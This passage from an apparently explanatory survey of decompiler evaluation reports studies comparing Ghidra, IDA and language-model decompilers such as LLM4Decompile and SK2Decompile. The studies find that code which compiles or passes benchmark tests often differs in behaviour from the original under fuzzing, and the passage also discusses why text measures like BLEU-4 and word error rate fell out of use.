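| IDA | 445 of 640 | 15 | 117 |
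| Ghidra | 470 of 640 | 5 | 102 |

More than two thirds of the programs compiled, but very few did exactly what the original did. The test is strict because each program contains 30 functions on average and a single wrong value rules out full credit. Where the researchers could observe the inputs and outputs of individual functions, IDA's matched 83.3% of the time.

Decompiled code from programs compiled at O3 was the least readable but behaved correctly most often. However, IDA ranked first and Ghidra second on both readability ratings and behaviour. As with BLEU on HumanEval, two measures can rank systems in the same order even when they give different results for individual programs.

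### Passing tests and preserving behaviour

Liu, Raff and Micinski checked how much the tests in existing decompilation benchmarks miss. They used fuzzing, in which a program generates many varied inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. They ran each original function and its decompiled version on the same inputs, then compared the return values, the data written to memory and any crashes.

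One function converts a position in a sequence into coordinates on a grid of columns. The columns form bands of six, with a narrower band at the end. The benchmark's ten tests never reach that final band. SK2Decompile and LLM4Decompile both passed all ten, but they matched the original on only 70 and 66 of 100 generated inputs. For one of these inputs, SK2Decompile's version returns (8, −2) instead of (12, 6). The plain output of Ghidra and IDA matched the original on all 100 inputs.

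On the benchmarks with tests, the nine model-based and two rule-based configurations produced 12,133 candidates that passed every test. Of these, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on at least one generated input, and in 77% of those cases the program gave a different result without crashing. The highest rate for a single system on one benchmark was 13%. These rates of differing behaviour are minimums, because more inputs might reveal more differences, but they are small enough that existing tests remain a much better guide to behaviour than any text measure covered so far.

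The errors in judging whole systems were larger when the researchers looked only at whether code compiled. They took 291 functions from real projects that had no tests of their own:

| System | Compiles | Matches the original on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% |
| IDA | 81% | 78% |
| LLM4Decompile, rewriting Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% |
| SK2Decompile, rewriting IDA's output | 41% | 32% |

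LLM4Decompile raised the share of Ghidra's output that compiled by 15 points, but lowered the share that behaved correctly by 12 points. Nearly all of Ghidra's compiled functions were correct, so a user could trust them, but almost a third of LLM4Decompile's were wrong.

Invented names may partly explain why code that compiles can still behave differently from the original. When the decompiler Ghidra can't recover a type or a field (a named part of a data structure), it leaves a visible placeholder, which often stops the code from compiling. A language model tends to replace the placeholder with something plausible. Among compiled functions from the real projects, 53% of those with an invented field, type or called function behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of the rest. This doesn't prove that the inventions caused the differences, because harder functions may lead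 to both inventions and errors. However, the gap remained among functions of similar length.

In security work, such changes can hide the fault an analyst is looking for. The researchers also decompiled 287 functions with known vulnerabilities. LLM4Decompile's output compiled for 183 of them, and in 25 of those, an input that crashed the original no longer caused a crash. Someone testing the recovered code would have concluded the program was safe.

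One way to combine the measures is to apply them in order. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) describes D-LiFT, a system that rates code for readability only if it first passes a correctness check. This prevents a clean but wrong function, such as Angr's, from scoring well on readability. The paper criticises the readability score for relying on superficial features, such as variable names and `goto` statements.

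### What became of word error rate and BLEU-4

None of these decompilation papers uses word error rate or BLEU-4 as a main measure, though *VulDec* and *CoDe-R* still report BLEU-4. *Decompile-Bench* includes BLEU-4 only as part of CodeBLEU. The measure closest to word error rate in these papers is edit similarity, which Tan, Luo and colleagues adopted because earlier decompiler papers had used it. Like Tan, Tian and colleagues, they use it to assess readability and use tests to assess correctness.

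Tan, Luo and colleagues attribute their low similarity scores mainly to the loss of variable names and to optimisation, which rearranges the code. Any text measure penalises a decompiler for guessing the original names or arrangement wrong, even when the error is harmless. The templates in the 2019 experiment had largely hidden this problem.

Measuring execution accuracy also became more practical once researchers had translated HumanEval and MBPP into C, because a decompiler could then be evaluated on hundreds of functions that already had tests. And users increasingly want to run the recovered code. Liu, Huang and colleagues list automated patching and moving programs to other kinds of processor among the code's uses, and both require it to work.

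Tan, Li and colleagues also object to the usual way of training models to predict each token of the reference. It may penalize a misplaced semicolon, which stops a program from compiling, about as much as a different but equally good variable name. Word error rate has the same fault. Their system recovers structure and names in separate steps. They dropped edit similarity from their main measures and score structure with R2I and names with an AI judge. Li and colleagues had based their case for word error rate on the same division between structure and lexicon.
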